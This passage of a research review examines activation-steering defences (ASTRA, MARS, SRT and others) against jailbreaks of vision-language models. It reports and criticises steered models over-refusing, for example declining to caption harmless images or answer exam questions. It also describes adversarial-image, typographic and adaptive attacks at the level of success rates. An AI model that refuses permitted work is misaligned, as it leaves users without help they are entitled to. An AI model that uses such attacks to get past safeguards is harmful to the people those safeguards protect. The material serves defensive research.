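| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.75 → 8.75 | 55.00 → 25.00 | 22.50 → 6.25 |
| Qwen2-VL | 20.00 → 11.25 | 61.25 → 40.00 | 38.75 → 33.75 |

The vector transferred well to typographic attacks on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, but much less well on Qwen2-VL. On images that combined a picture with text, attack success on Qwen2-VL fell from 61.25% to 40.00%. On images with only text, ASTRA stopped just 4 more of the 80 attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

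ASTRA transferred better to other adversarial images. Wang and colleagues tested it on 55 new harmful requests and 12 pictures unlike the originals, such as sketches and paintings. With the smallest perturbation limit, attack success fell from 69.09% to 1.82% on LLaVA, from 70.91% to 5.45% on MiniGPT-4 and from 74.55% to 21.82% on Qwen2-VL. Results were similar for images made with two other optimisation methods.

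ASTRA also helped against a text-only attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. On Qwen2-VL, the attack's success rate fell from 81.82% to 30.91%, and the drop was larger on the other two models. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* lists reliance on a single modality among ASTRA's limitations, but in this test a vector derived from images also reduced the success of a text attack.

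Wang and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They suggest that text and image jailbreaks exploit different mechanisms, because the jailbreak vector derived from text did poorly against adversarial images. But they also explain ASTRA's wide transfer by proposing a common harmful direction that exists regardless of how an attack works. If such a direction exists, it should be possible to derive it from text too.

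ASTRA is less effective against an attacker who knows about the defence and optimises images against the steered model. At the smallest perturbation limit, such attacks succeeded 13.64% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 30.00% on LLaVA and 58.16% on Qwen2-VL, where little protection remained.

### Image descriptions in place of refusals

The wide transfer may have an explanation less favorable to ASTRA, because some of the steered models' replies are not refusals. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks LLaVA for a plan to manipulate stock prices and attaches an adversarial picture of a lizard. The unsteered model writes the plan, while the model steered with ASTRA describes a lizard on a branch and adds that someone may have manipulated the image.

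The effect of steering varies between models. In a typographic example, the image contains a phrase about evading taxes, and the user asks for the steps. The steered LLaVA explains how the man in the picture can walk safely through traffic. When asked to write a computer virus, MiniGPT-4 replies that the image isn't showing up and that it doesn't understand the question. Qwen2-VL gives a standard refusal to a request about illegal drugs.

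A few selected examples can't show how common such replies are. Wang and colleagues checked the quality of replies by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. On adversarial images with harmful requests, perplexity rose from 3.68 to 8.59 for LLaVA and from 6.80 to 8.86 for Qwen2-VL, which they consider reasonable. But perplexity is a poor check for this problem, because a fluent description of a lizard can have low perplexity even when it doesn't answer the user's request.

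Steering a model away from compliance does not necessarily make it refuse. Steered models fall back on describing the picture, perhaps partly because the centre h₀ comes from answers that describe photographs. These descriptions do not give the user harmful instructions, but they are weak evidence that ASTRA restores the model's own judgement about what to refuse.

### Harmless inputs and speed

Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. The table shows scores without and with ASTRA, where higher is better. The last column is the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that the model answered.

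| Model | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.40 → 20.62 | 35.90 → 35.82 | 87.60 → 87.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.62 → 30.55 | 72.94 → 73.23 | 98.00 → 98.80 |
| Qwen2-VL | 49.13 → 48.66 | 78.00 → 78.69 | 73.60 → 74.00 |

The XSTest results suggest that ASTRA does not increase refusals of harmless questions that sound harmful. But XSTest contains only text, and neither MM-Vet nor MMBench focuses on harmless pictures that look dangerous. Wang and colleagues also identified refusals by matching strings, which would count an irrelevant reply as an answer.

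ASTRA increased the time per generated token on Qwen2-VL only slightly, from 27.43 to 27.98 milliseconds. JailGuard, a defence that alters the input image several times and compares the replies, took 245.42 milliseconds. When attacks could change pixels without limit, they succeeded equally often against both defences on Qwen2-VL (15.45%), but ASTRA's toxicity score was much lower (0.07% against 27.76%).

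In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran ASTRA to compare it with their own steering method. They tested eight types of input, with 40 harmful requests each, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. ASTRA reduced average attack success from 62.8% to 9.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 24.4% to 9.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

On a 7B version of MiniGPT-4, the average attack success rate fell only from 25.6% to 22.5%. The rates that Zeng and colleagues list for the individual attacks without steering average 23.8%, not 25.6%, so the benefit is even smaller. ASTRA reduced the number of successful FigStep attacks from 39 to 2 on LLaVA, but only from 21 to 20 on MiniGPT-4. How well it transfers to typographic attacks evidently depends on the model, as Wang and colleagues' own results for Qwen2-VL suggest. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack that shuffles parts of the input succeeded 13 times with ASTRA and 7 times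 without it.

Zeng and colleagues also found larger drops in performance and speed than Wang and colleagues did. MM-Vet scores fell by 2.5 to 3.6 points on all three models, and LLaVA's average response time on MM-Vet rose from 1.71 to 2.52 seconds. Zeng and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and they used different models and settings. Longer answers may also explain the difference in speed, since Wang and colleagues measured time per token and Zeng and colleagues measured time per response.

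## Applying a refusal direction learned from text to images: MARS

In the ASTRA experiments, Wang and colleagues got worse results with directions from text than with one from images. A text direction that worked on pictures would still be convenient, because harmful requests are much easier to collect than harmful images. In June 2026, D'Incà and colleagues tested this directly and found that a refusal direction from text makes models refuse more unsafe pictures, but often makes them refuse many safe ones too. Their defence, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), is designed to increase refusal of unsafe pictures without this over-refusal, and it requires no training or harmful images.

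### A text direction tested on pictures

D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer from 100 harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct dataset and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then steered Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B one layer at a time, using the rescaling formula, h′ = h + α(r·h)r. They first set α to 1 and asked each model to caption pictures from ViSU, a set of about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The typed request is harmless and doesn't depend on whether the picture is safe, so a difference in refusal between the two groups must come from the pictures. Few experiments on earlier steering methods isolate the picture's effect this well.

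At the vast majority of layers, the steered models refused more of the unsafe images than of the safe ones. But at the layers where they refused the most unsafe images, they could also refuse many safe ones. At layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe images. Increasing α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more images of both kinds and lowered their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Strong steering worked poorly on Gemma 3, whose safety was already getting worse at α = 2.

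Yin and colleagues independently found that steering along their text-derived refusal direction raised refusal of attack images by an average of 17 percentage points across five VLMs and three layers in each, while a random direction lowered it by 1 point. The effect again varied greatly by layer and model. At layer 20 of Pixtral-12B, refusal rose from 18.8% to 77.1%, but at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B it stayed at 15.9%.

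D'Incà and colleagues describe their study as the first analysis of textual refusal directions in multimodal models, but this overlooks some earlier work. In February 2025, *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steered LLaVA-1.5-7B along directions computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless typed questions, but only when an activation lay on the harmful side. Attack success fell from 34% to 6% with a blank image attached, and from 72% to 6% on a benchmark where the request depends on both the text and the image. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked the quality of replies with perplexity but did not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so they could have missed the side effect that MARS addresses.

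Other abilities can also transfer from text. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that vectors from a VLM's text-only language model improved its visual reasoning, and that a simple shift between average activations worked best overall. Transfer from text to audio seems harder. According to *SARSteer*, which presents a defence for audio models, steering methods designed for language models fail on spoken input because its activations are too far from those of text.

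### Why the models refused safe pictures

To find out why steering affected safe images, D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma 3's activations for 100 safe and 100 unsafe images alongside those for the text requests. Both groups of images had large projections onto the refusal direction. Most of the activation at the last input token seemed to reflect the presence of an image, and this shared part happened to point towards refusal. The rescaling formula multiplies the component along r, so it pushed both groups towards refusal.

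They also computed a separation score, which is the average cosine similarity between r and the activations for unsafe images minus the same average for safe images. The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models.

MARS addresses this by centering the activations, which means subtracting a neutral mean μ. For each model, μ is the average activation on images filled with random colours, which contain nothing safe or unsafe. Very few images are needed to estimate it. MARS made Qwen3-VL refuse 77.8% of unsafe pictures when μ was estimated from 8 coloured images, and 78.5% with 128.

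A two-dimensional example shows what centering does. Let r = (1, 0) and μ = (5, 2).

| | Safe image | Unsafe image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (4.5, 3) | (6, 2.5) | |
| Projection onto r | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Cosine similarity to r | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Centred activation | (−0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | |
| Projection after centering | −0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Cosine similarity after centering | −0.45 | 0.89 | 1.34 |

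Before centering, both images have positive projections onto the refusal direction. Centering makes the safe image's projection negative while the unsafe image's stays positive, so a rule that steers only inputs with positive projections will leave the safe image alone.

However, the difference between the two projections is 1.5 both before and after centering. Centering subtracts the same amount from every projection, so it moves the zero point but can't move safe and unsafe images further apart along r. The cosine similarities do move apart, mainly because the centred activations are much shorter. D'Incà and colleagues report that centering raised their separation score across layers and models, and take this as evidence that it recovers a safety signal missing from the original activations. But their score uses cosines, so it would rise even if the projections were no better separated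 than before.

Putting the zero point in the right place is still very useful. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) made a similar argument for text-only models in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so describing refusal this way requires a reference point as well as a direction. In ten models, their steering method, which uses both, controlled refusal more precisely than earlier methods. It also worked in models where simply removing the direction produced incoherent text.

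*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that multimodal inputs instead compress the separation between harmful and harmless inputs along the refusal direction. This would be a harder problem for centering, because subtracting a constant cannot undo compression at the layer where it is measured. The paper's remedy changes the activation itself, which allows later layers to detect the harm again.

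MARS uses the centred activation only for measurement and changes the original activation. Unlike CMRM, it does not remove the image's shift, so the decoder keeps the information about the picture that the shift carries.

The plain coloured images also serve as the zero point, and MARS steers anything further towards refusal than they are. This could include a harmless photograph of a kitchen knife. The zero point may not be equally neutral in every model, since Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank image makes some models stricter and others looser.

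### The gate and the length of the step

Like ASTRA, MARS has a one-sided gate, so it steers only if the centred activation h_c = h − μ has a positive projection onto r. It then computes a steering vector s along r:

s = max(r·h_c, 0) r

To set the strength, D'Incà and colleagues use two averages, or centroids, from the text data, one for requests the model accepted (m₁) and one for requests it refused (m₂). The distance from the activation to the nearer centroid is the radius R:

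R = min(‖h_c − m₁‖, ‖h_c − m₂‖)

h′ = h + (R/‖s‖) s

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. They call the sphere of radius R around the activation a trust region. A step within it is meant to keep the activation in the region that the text data covers, while a longer step might move it somewhere the decoder can't handle.

Dividing s by its length cancels the size of the projection. When the gate is open, the formula becomes h′ = h + Rr, so the step has length R however small the projection is.

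Suppose the centroids in this example are (−3, 2) for accepted requests and (3, 2) for refused ones. The centred unsafe image at (1, 0.5) is 2.5 from the nearer centroid, so MARS moves it 2.5 units along r, from 1 to 3.5. Another image at (0.01, 0.5), barely over the line, is about 3.3 from the nearer centroid, so MARS moves it 3.3 units, to about 3.4. MARS therefore moves the doubtful image farther than the clearly unsafe one, and the two end up in almost the same place. An image at (−0.01, 0.5) would not move, because it is on the other side of the line.

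MARS is therefore adaptive in a narrower sense than its description suggests. The steering strength depends on the image's distance from the text data, not on how much the image looks like something to refuse, and the gate only turns steering on or off. A harmless image that lands slightly on the wrong side of the gate is steered as strongly as a harmful one at the same distance from the text data.

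The trust region can also let MARS move an image too far. R is the distance to a centroid, which may lie in any direction, but the step always goes along r. If the centroids in the example were at a height of 20.5 instead of 2, the unsafe image would be about 20 units from the nearer one, and MARS would move it from 1 to about 21 along r, far beyond the refusal centroid at 3.

Whether this happens depends on which average D'Incà and colleagues subtract when they centre the text centroids, which the paper doesn't say. If it is the mean of the coloured images, the subtraction cancels out and R is the full distance between an image activation and a text centroid, which may be large. If it is an average over text, the subtraction removes most of that distance, so R is smaller.

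MARS makes this change at one layer, at all positions in the input and at the first generated token. It doesn't steer later tokens, because the first one largely determines how the reply continues. It needs no extra passes through the model, and running times were about the same with and without it.

### Choosing the layer from text

The transfer test showed that the choice of layer matters, but picking it by trying harmful images would defeat the purpose of the method. MARS chooses with text, using a second set of 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 more instructions from Alpaca. Each layer gets a score for each of the following:

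- the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a direction computed from the second set, which is low if the direction depends on the particular requests;
- the share of requests in the second set whose activations are closer to the correct centroid than to the wrong one;
- how far the harmless requests lie, on average, on the harmless side of the midpoint between the centroids, measured along r.

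D'Incà and colleagues rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 across layers, add up the scores for each layer, and steer the layer with the highest total. The chosen layers ranged from 22 to 26 in the five models they tested.

The second score mattered most to the choice of layer. Without it, the method chose a different layer in Molmo2-8B, and refusal of unsafe images fell from 68.1% to 12.3%. In InternVL 3.5, removing it raised refusal of safe images from 10.3% to 32.8%. In the two Qwen models, the method chose the same layer whichever score was missing. Steering every layer instead of one was much worse, and left Molmo2 and Gemma 3 refusing less than 1% of the unsafe images.

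### Captions of safe and unsafe images

The table shows the percentage of ViSU images that each model refused to caption. D'Incà and colleagues identified refusals by keyword matching.

| Model | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS without centering | Safe, no steering | Safe, MARS | Safe, MARS without centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
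| Molmo2-8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 97.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

The result for Qwen3-VL is impressive for a method that never uses a harmful image. The result for InternVL is harder to accept, because a model that refuses to describe one in ten harmless images would annoy most users.

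The ablation shows that the results depend heavily on the zero point. Without centering, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images, a slightly higher rate than for the unsafe ones. Qwen3-VL was an exception, refusing almost all of the unsafe images and 14.8% of the safe ones without centering. This corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.1, compared with 2.8 for the full method. For that model, centering seems to have raised the refusal threshold without improving discrimination, as expected if centering only moves the zero point.

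The same calculation helps show whether a model has become better at distinguishing unsafe images from safe ones or just refuses more often. MARS raised d′ from about 0.2 to 1.9 in Molmo2, from 2.0 to 2.8 in Qwen3-VL and from 1.4 to 1.8 in InternVL. In Gemma 3, d′ went from about 2.2 to 2.1, so the additional refusals appear to come from a lower threshold for refusing. These figures are rough because d′ is very sensitive to rounding when a model refuses only 0.1% of the safe images. But the gain in Molmo2 is far too large to be a rounding effect, and is good evidence that a direction learned from text can separate unsafe images from safe ones.

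Removing the gate hardly changed refusal rates on ViSU and lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. This makes sense because the ungated formula pushes activations with negative projections away from refusal, and the models were already captioning nearly all of those images.

D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with AdaSteer, an adaptive steering method for text-only models. AdaSteer barely raised refusal of unsafe images in any of the five models, so a method that works on text does not necessarily work on images. They also tested SASA, which trains a classifier on activations from multimodal data and replaces unsafe answers with a fixed refusal. On Gemma 3, SASA refused 90.0% of the unsafe images but also 71.1% of the safe ones.

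MARS even helped LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model with weak safety training. The model refused only 33 of the 100 harmful requests used to compute the direction and almost none of the unsafe images. MARS raised its refusal rate on unsafe images by 28.1 percentage points.

Refusing to caption a picture is less clearly the right behaviour, because nobody in this test asks for help with anything harmful. A content moderator, or a blind person who wants to know what someone has sent them, has a good reason to ask for a description of an unpleasant image. ViSU is a good test of whether a direction learned from text responds to what a picture shows. But a high refusal rate on it is only a proxy for safety, since a model could refuse to describe a weapon and still explain how to build one.

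### Harmful activities in pictures and videos

HADES is closer to real requests for harmful help. Recent models refuse most of its openly harmful typed requests, so D'Incà and colleagues replaced each with a neutral one stating that the image shows an activity and asking how to perform it. The table shows refusal rates (%).

| Model | Original request | Neutral request | Neutral request, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
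| Gemma 3 4B | 85.7 | 17.9 | 59.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 89.4 | 17.2 | 95.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 76.6 | 16.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 62.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 | 65.3 | 99.5 |

(The paper elsewhere gives 92.0% for Molmo2 with MARS.) The low refusal rates without steering therefore come from the team's own prompt, not the standard benchmark. The prompt is reasonable, since MM-SafetyBench uses very similar ones, and it shows how much these models rely on the typed words. With MARS, every model except Gemma 3 refused the neutral request more often than it had refused the openly harmful one.

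This result may overstate how well steering works, because HADES has no harmless pictures and so can't test whether a steered model would also refuse harmless requests, such as how to chop vegetables. On MM-SafetyBench itself, the gains varied more between models. Refusal rose from 46.3% to 85.3% in Qwen3-VL but only from 23.7% to 32.5% in Gemma 3. In Qwen3.5, AdaSteer did slightly better than MARS, with 80.0% against 76.9%.

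Counting refusal phrases also causes problems. With MARS, 88.3% of InternVL's replies to the HADES requests contained a refusal phrase, but the judge model Llama Guard rated only 79.8% of the replies safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe. Some of these may have apologised and then given the instructions. Llama Guard, which received the original harmful request instead of the pictures, may have misjudged others. Such disagreement is common. When Yin and colleagues scored the same replies with a phrase list and with a judge, the agreement between the labels was only 0.43.

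The direction also transferred to video. On Video-SafetyBench, which pairs 2,264 harmful videos with harmless-sounding requests, MARS raised refusal from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 28.8% to 69.2% in Molmo2. InternVL rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The paper presents this as a relative gain similar to the others, but the model still answered nearly nine in ten requests. Videos and images reach the decoder through the same kind of visual encoder, so transfer from images to video is a smaller change than transfer from text to images.

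Some of the published examples suggest that the video results include unnecessary refusals. In one, a sign in the video reads "Stop the Candidate", and the user asks how to organise the activity to show public opposition to a candidate. Without steering, Qwen3-VL explains how to plan a lawful demonstration. With MARS, it first says it can't help with illegal or harmful activities and then explains how to plan a peaceful protest. The phrase list counts this as a refusal and therefore as an improvement, although the advice is much the same. In another example, Molmo2 with MARS declines to explain how someone caught the fish in a video. The study did not test harmless videos, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

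### A large loss on exam questions

MARS had almost no effect on MMMU accuracy in four of the five models, but Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. Its accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. D'Incà and colleagues call this "modest over-refusal", which considerably understates how often the model stopped answering ordinary academic questions.

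This problem did not appear on ViSU, where Qwen3.5 with MARS refused only 0.6% of the safe images. Low over-refusal on captions evidently does not guarantee low over-refusal on other tasks. One possible reason is that the activation at the last input token depends on the typed request as well as the image, so a zero point that suits a short caption request may not suit a long multiple-choice question.

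The ablation fits this explanation. Qwen3.5 scored 25.8% on MMMU-Pro without centering and 24.5% with it, so the coloured images did not provide a useful zero point for these questions. The paper gives no refusal rates for MMMU, and some of the lost accuracy could come from wrong answers instead of refusals. Steering does not always lower accuracy, since AdaSteer raised the same model's scores to 52.0% on MMMU and 41.0% on MMMU-Pro.

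## Whether harmful text and harmful images use the same internal signals

D'Incà and colleagues showed that a refusal direction learned from text can make a model refuse unsafe pictures. Without steering, a model has to detect the danger in a picture and then start a refusal. Steering can start the refusal directly, so it may work even when the model fails to detect the danger. The result therefore doesn't show that models recognise harm in pictures the same way they recognise it in text.

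In text-only models, detecting harm and triggering refusal seem to be separate processes. Zhao and colleagues found different directions for the two, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result for a multilingual model. In that model, harmful and harmless requests differed most in a middle layer, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The two directions were almost at right angles in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

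Earlier work focused on transferring safety from text to images. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) argued that safety training on text fails to carry over to images because the decoder's activations for the two are poorly aligned. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) extended text-based safety to images by adding tensors (arrays of numbers) at the model's input. Three studies from 2026 give more detail on what harmful text and harmful images share inside the decoder.

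### Searching for safety neurons

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li and colleagues searched ten VLMs for neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes at the last input token, and each model has about a million of them. They used nearly the same search for harmful text and harmful pictures, so a difference in the results should come from the models rather than the method.

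The text search used 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. The picture search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images. Every image came with the same typed request to list the steps of the activity shown, so the wording gave no hint of whether the picture was harmful.

The search works in three stages:

1. It looks for neurons whose values differ between harmful inputs that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered.
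2. It sets each of these candidates to its average value on harmless inputs and measures how much less likely the model becomes to open its reply with a refusal.
3. It disables the confirmed neurons and searches again, because other neurons can take over when one stops working.

Changing almost any neuron might shift the output slightly, so Li and colleagues ran the same test on 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool. They confirmed a candidate only if its effect stood out from the controls' effects after a correction for multiple comparisons. They also repeated the search, finding 76, 22 and 7 text neurons over three rounds in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a single round would have missed more than a quarter of them.

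Each model had 48 to 130 text neurons, or roughly 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered refusal of held-out harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. The search using images found 0 to 9 neurons per model.

The next table shows how often seven of the models refused harmful pictures paired with the neutral request, and by how many percentage points this rate changed when each set of neurons was disabled.

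| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful pictures refused (%) | Change without text neurons | Change without visual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 89.2 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
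| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4 | +0.2 | – |

Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful pictures by about 20 points on average across the ten models, even though the typed request was harmless. Refusing a picture therefore depends partly on neurons that Li and colleagues found using text alone. Disabling the visual neurons had no consistent effect, and refusal became more common in six of the eight models that had such neurons.

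Disabling a single visual neuron in Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out pictures from the collection used to find it, but did not lower refusal on a different set. Li and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond to surface features of the original images. More than four-fifths of the harmful images in the original collection came from one dataset.

Finding no neurons that pass the test can also mean different things, depending on how often the model refuses. Gemma-4-31B had none, even though it refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the search. GLM-4.1V also had none, but it refused only 5.7%, so there was hardly any refusal to explain.

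The name "safety neuron" is a little misleading, because the search measures only refusal. It could select a neuron that helps detect harm, triggers refusal or just influences how the model words a refusal. Wording clearly explains some of the results. On a separate set of harmful requests, disabling Gemma-4-31B's text neurons cut replies with stock refusal phrases by 23.5 points, but refusals identified by a judge model fell by only 2 points, because the model mostly went on refusing in other words. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the same two measures fell by 22.5 and 21.0 points, so disabling the neurons changed whether the model refused.

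### Five directions or fifty?

A signal spread over thousands of neurons can still lie along a single direction, so the lack of visual neurons does not rule out a simple visual signal. Li and colleagues therefore also used generalised eigenvalue decomposition, which finds the directions that best separate two sets of activations. In a common form, it compares how much the two sets vary:

C_m u = λ C_b u

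C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless activations, which describe how each set varies around its average. For each solution u, λ is the variance of the harmful activations along u divided by that of the harmless ones. If the harmless activations have variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, and the harmful ones have variances of 4 and 3, the ratios are 1 and 3. The method therefore picks the second axis, even though the harmful activations vary more along the first.

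Li and colleagues removed the top k directions at one layer and counted refusals by keyword. As a control, they removed k random directions. The table shows the change in refusal rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points.

| Directions removed (k) | Text | Text, random | Pictures | Pictures, random | Pictures, beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
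| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The effect on text levels off after about five directions, while the effect on images keeps growing up to fifty. Li and colleagues conclude that five directions can capture text safety but that visual safety requires at least fifty.

The results are weak evidence for this conclusion. Removing five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, so these directions hardly capture text refusal. Because they were removed at only one layer, later layers may have restored the signal. Arditi and colleagues got a much larger effect by removing a single direction at every layer.

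For images, much of the growth also appears with random directions. After subtracting the random control, one direction accounts for 25 points and fifty account for 28, so nearly all of the specific effect in this model comes from the first direction. In three Qwen3-VL models, the effect does grow between five and fifty directions, from 7 to 42 points in the 2B model, but Li and colleagues published no random control for these models. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the complexity of visual safety from the complexity of visual information in general.

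The random control suggests another reason why the search found so few visual neurons. Refusals of images seem easy to disrupt, so disabling control neurons may also have had sizeable effects, which would have made real visual neurons harder to distinguish.

The neuron results are therefore better evidence than the number of directions. They show that refusing harmful text and refusing harmful images involve some of the same internal mechanisms, but they don't show how a model detects harm in an image.

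### When a harmless request and a picture combine

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests that become harmful only when combined with an image. In one example, the user asks for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item" and includes an image of a pistol. In other cases the image is also harmless by itself, as when someone with a huge pile of burgers wants a slogan for eating them all in 24 hours. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text contained the harmful cues, compared with 53.3% when the image did.

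Xiao and colleagues examined 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous detail. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail without treating it as a danger. With the pistol, the model corrected the user, pointed out that the item was a firearm, and then gave general tips for swapping its parts. (A reply that doesn't mention a detail doesn't prove that the model missed it, so the true share of overlooked details may be below 37%.)

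This agrees with Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' finding that models often detect a hazard but still judge the image safe. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) found that VLMs reliably interpret a harmless image and a harmless caption separately but fail to work out how the two become harmful together.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the layers involved in refusal give too little attention to harmful content in images. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text tokens, while harmful image tokens received 2.98% of the attention on image tokens. But these shares are hard to compare because an image has many more tokens than the text. If attention were spread evenly, one token in a 20-token request would receive 5%, while one token in a 1,000-token image would receive 0.1%.

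### A direction from refused text

If the model notices danger in a picture without acting on it, a signal from harmful text might supply the missing push. To test this, Xiao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each layer:

v = mean(harmful text that the model refused) − mean(risky image-text pairs that it answered)

Unlike the direction in MARS, v depends partly on images. It may contain harmfulness, refusal and anything else that distinguishes the two datasets.

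They added v at every token position, one layer at a time, and measured how much more likely the model became to begin with a refusal. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, directions from many layers made the model more likely to refuse the risky pairs. The effect was especially large in what Xiao and colleagues call refusal layers, where a direction from harmful text strongly pushes the model towards refusing even harmless inputs. These are mainly layers 19 to 30 in Qwen and 20 to 48 in Gemma.

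Adding v slightly earlier, at layer 16 in Qwen and layer 15 in Gemma, was more useful because it increased refusal of risky pairs much more than refusal of harmless questions about pictures. Xiao and colleagues interpret these earlier directions as a coarse "safety awareness" that leads the model to assess risk, rather than triggering refusal directly.

Because v is the same for every input, it carries no information about which pairs are risky. To produce the selectivity, later layers must combine v with something that already differs between the risky and harmless inputs. That difference could be information about danger that the model encodes but doesn't act on, as Xiao and colleagues' account implies. It could also be more superficial, since the risky and harmless inputs came from different benchmarks.

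Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), starts with v from the most selective layer and token position. It then trains this vector, v₀, while the model's weights stay fixed, to reduce the following loss:

L = λ₁[R_risky(v₀) − R_risky(v)]₊ + λ₂KL_harmless(v) + λ₃[E_risky(v₀) − E_risky(v)]₊ + λ₄E_harmless(v)

R is the refusal score, KL measures how much steering changes the model's next-token predictions, and E is the relative change in activation at a later refusal layer. The brackets [ ]₊ turn negative values into zero. The loss penalises v for affecting risky pairs less than v₀ did, or for disturbing harmless inputs. Training used 300 risky examples from VLSBench and 217 harmless ones from MM-Vet, and took about 30 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

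The table compares the models without steering, with v₀ and with the trained vector. The middle columns show unsafe response rates (%), and higher MME scores are better. In SIUO the text and image are each harmless on their own, while in VLSBench the image is harmful.

| Model and vector | SIUO | VLSBench | FigStep | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 46.70 | 34.09 | 28.6 | 2390 |
| v₀ | 25.14 | 3.88 | 12.6 | 2371 |
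| SRT | 19.76 | 1.47 | 8.2 | 2389 |
| Gemma-3-12B, none | 68.86 | 69.43 | 31.8 | 2111 |
| v₀ | 11.37 | 1.29 | 0.0 | 2002 |
| SRT | 23.35 | 2.96 | 1.0 | 2084 |

In Qwen, most of the benefit came from the simple difference in means, before any training. In Gemma, training recovered most of the lost utility but made the model somewhat less safe. ShiftDC only reduced Qwen's SIUO rate to 42.51% and slightly raised its VLSBench rate. SRT did less well on the HoliSafe benchmark, where the unsafe rate for harmless requests with harmful images only fell from more than 92% to about 64% in both models. HoliSafe was scored by refusal keywords, so some of the remaining failures may be safe replies without a refusal phrase.

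SRT raised the share of Qwen's SIUO replies that were both safe and helpful from 38.18% to 69.88%, so it does more than make the model refuse everything. But Xiao and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless pictures that look dangerous. The almost unchanged MM-Vet scores they report are weak evidence because the harmless training examples came from MM-Vet.

Some replies suggest that steering makes the model use information it already had from the image. In one case, a user asks how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation, and the picture shows a woman pointing a gun at a man. Unsteered Qwen gives ordinary communication advice. With SRT, it refuses and describes the gun. That detail can't have come from the steering vector, so it must have come from the image. This is only one example, but the reply is closer to a real judgement about the picture than ASTRA's lizard description.

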